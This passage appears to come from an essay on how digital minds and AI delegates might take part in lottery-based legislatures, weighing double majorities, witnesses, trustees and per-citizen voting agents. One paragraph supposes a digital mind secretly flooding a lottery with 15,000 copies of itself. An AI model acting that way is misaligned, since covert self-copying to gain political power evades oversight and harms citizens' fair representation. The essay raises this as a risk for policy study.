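A speed limit would also waste talent. The assembly could instead let digital members work as fast as they liked if they shared the results with everyone, but 450 people couldn't read them all. Giving every member the same number of assistants wouldn't make them equally effective either. Sharp and colleagues note that the benefit people get from agents depends on their own knowledge and skill, so a lawyer might get more from ten assistants than a cleaner would.

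### Wealth outside the assembly

Digital minds might not be rich on average. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people can copy workers cheaply, competition could push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware. The money would then go to the owners of scarce things such as chips, energy and land. A few of those owners might be digital minds, and a rich digital mind could fund experts, fill the agenda with its own proposals and offer members jobs, as a human company could.

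A digital mind that enters 15,000 copies of itself in a lottery might also keep the plan secret more easily than a sponsor who recruits 15,000 humans, because at least one of the humans is likely to talk to a journalist, and there may be no copy that wants to. Bostrom and Shulman think that campaign finance laws may need revision because they are based on the assumption that people coordinate only weakly.

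Drawing members by lot would do no more about resource gaps between humans and digital minds than it does about the wealth of rich humans. Taxes, disclosure rules and oversight juries are more promising remedies, and an elected government could use them too.

### Vetoes, witnesses and trustees

The table sets five designs against the mechanisms. Its entries are inferences, because nobody has tried any of these designs with digital minds.

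| Design | Owner's control | Built-in preferences | Speed and helpers | Voting alike | Outside wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal computing and staff | No effect | No effect | Much smaller gap | No effect | No effect |
| Isolated, publicly funded running | Much weaker | No effect | Easier to limit | No effect | Harder to reward members with computing power |
| Separate chambers with a double majority | Stronger if one owner dominates the digital chamber | Can block laws but not pass them alone | Smaller gap within each chamber | Can block laws but not pass them alone | Gains another place to block laws |
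| Human-only assembly with digital witnesses | Owner can coach the witness | Affect testimony but not votes | Still help to persuade | No digital votes | No effect |
| Human trustees for digital minds | No direct hold on the trustee | Trustee can discount them | Little effect in debate | Depends on how the trustees are chosen | Can concentrate on a few trustees |

Under a double majority, a law needs the support of more than half of the human members and more than half of the digital members, so neither group could dictate to the other. But a maker whose minds held 30 of the 50 digital seats would gain a veto, even though those seats would be only 6 percent of a shared chamber.

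Human vetoes of this kind have also served purposes their designers didn't intend. In 2015 the Northern Ireland Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the Democratic Unionist Party blocked it with a rule meant to protect unionists and nationalists from each other. If the digital chamber could delay laws for only a year, and only laws mainly about digital minds, an owner would gain less from controlling its majority.

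A human-only assembly could hear digital minds as witnesses. This would remove their votes and the advantages that depend on having a seat, but they could still greatly influence the briefing, where a fast and well-informed witness would be most persuasive. The assembly could reduce the owner's influence by questioning a copy on public machines, though the maker would still have shaped the copy's opinions. More basically, the design would deny a vote to minds that belong to the demos. Few people now think it was enough that women could petition parliaments long before they could vote.

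Trustees can represent beings that can't take part themselves. At an "interspecies council" for the River Roding in England, people spoke for the animals and plants that live there. In 2015, researchers in the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some groups of residents to plan as if they were living in 2060. These groups gave more weight to long-term needs than the groups who spoke for the present. But the residents speaking for 2060 had to guess what people then would want, and nobody from 2060 could correct them.

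Permanent trustees depend on the governments that create them. Welsh ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. Israel's parliament had a similar office from 2001, but let it lapse after one five-year term. New Zealand shared the power of appointment when it made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. The government chooses one of the river's two guardians, and Māori tribes with interests in the river choose the other.

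Trusteeship would suit digital minds best while people still disagreed about whether these minds had interests at all. A panel of 20 people drawn by lot could argue for them and would be harder to capture than a single commissioner. But unlike an eel or a person who hasn't been born, a digital mind that can explain what it wants could reasonably ask to choose its own trustee, and to dismiss one who represented it badly. The trustee would then start to look like an elected politician, with all the opportunities for campaign money that a lottery removes.

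### An AI delegate for every citizen

Some people would level influence by giving every citizen an AI representative instead of choosing a few citizens by lot. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that learns its owner's views and votes on every bill. The owner could decide how much freedom to give it and step in at any time. The proposal answers the complaint that most people never serve in a lottery-based legislature, and lobbyists could no longer concentrate on 450 known members.

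Lavi considers objections about populism, privacy and power. A swarm of delegates might follow public moods too quickly, so constitutional principles would need separate, slower procedures. Digital voting could expose people's opinions. Lavi replies that armies and banks already manage serious security risks, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. The second point is weak, because an employer could punish a worker for a vote whether or not most people still value secrecy.

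Lavi worries most that somebody powerful would have to build the system and then give that power away. Lavi answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the plan has at least a slight chance if people develop it and none if they don't. This is a reason to do research, but it doesn't show how to stop the builder from keeping control.

Gudiño-Rosero tested whether such agents could predict what people want. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on half the volunteers then predicted the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political views. The best model was right about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models generally did better than a rule that assumed people always preferred their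 own side's proposals.

All six models tested in this way were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. These were 2023 and 2024 models, and a delegate that had interviewed its owner would know much more. But uneven errors can change the result of a vote even when most predictions are right. Suppose that 48 percent of citizens support a bill, and that delegates misread a quarter of supporters and a quarter of opponents. The bill would get 49 percent and fail, as it should. If they instead misread 20 percent of supporters and 30 percent of opponents, it would get 54 percent and pass.

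Owners could correct these errors but may not bother. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through the site's own agents had ever revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails encouraging people to check. Correcting an agent's profile also affected only its later contributions, so earlier mistakes remained.

Differences in the quality of delegates would matter less for voting than for bargaining, because even the best delegate would cast only one vote. But they would still affect how accurately each vote reflected the person's views. A banker might pay for a delegate that checked with the banker on every important bill, while a cleaner relied on a free one that guessed. *Project Deal* suggests that the cleaner might not notice the difference.

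The delegates' makers could have enormous influence. If three companies served 100 million citizens equally, a small change to one model could affect about 33 million votes without anyone bribing a legislator. Gudiño-Rosero thinks competition between many models reduces this risk because people can switch, though also warns that private, open and state-backed models can all be captured. People who never check their delegate also have little reason to switch.

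A free public delegate for everyone would help those who couldn't afford a good private one. Sharp and colleagues warn that if a government guarantees access through a single provider, people may be locked in to that provider. If the government ran the delegates itself, the people whose laws were up for a vote would also control most of the voters.
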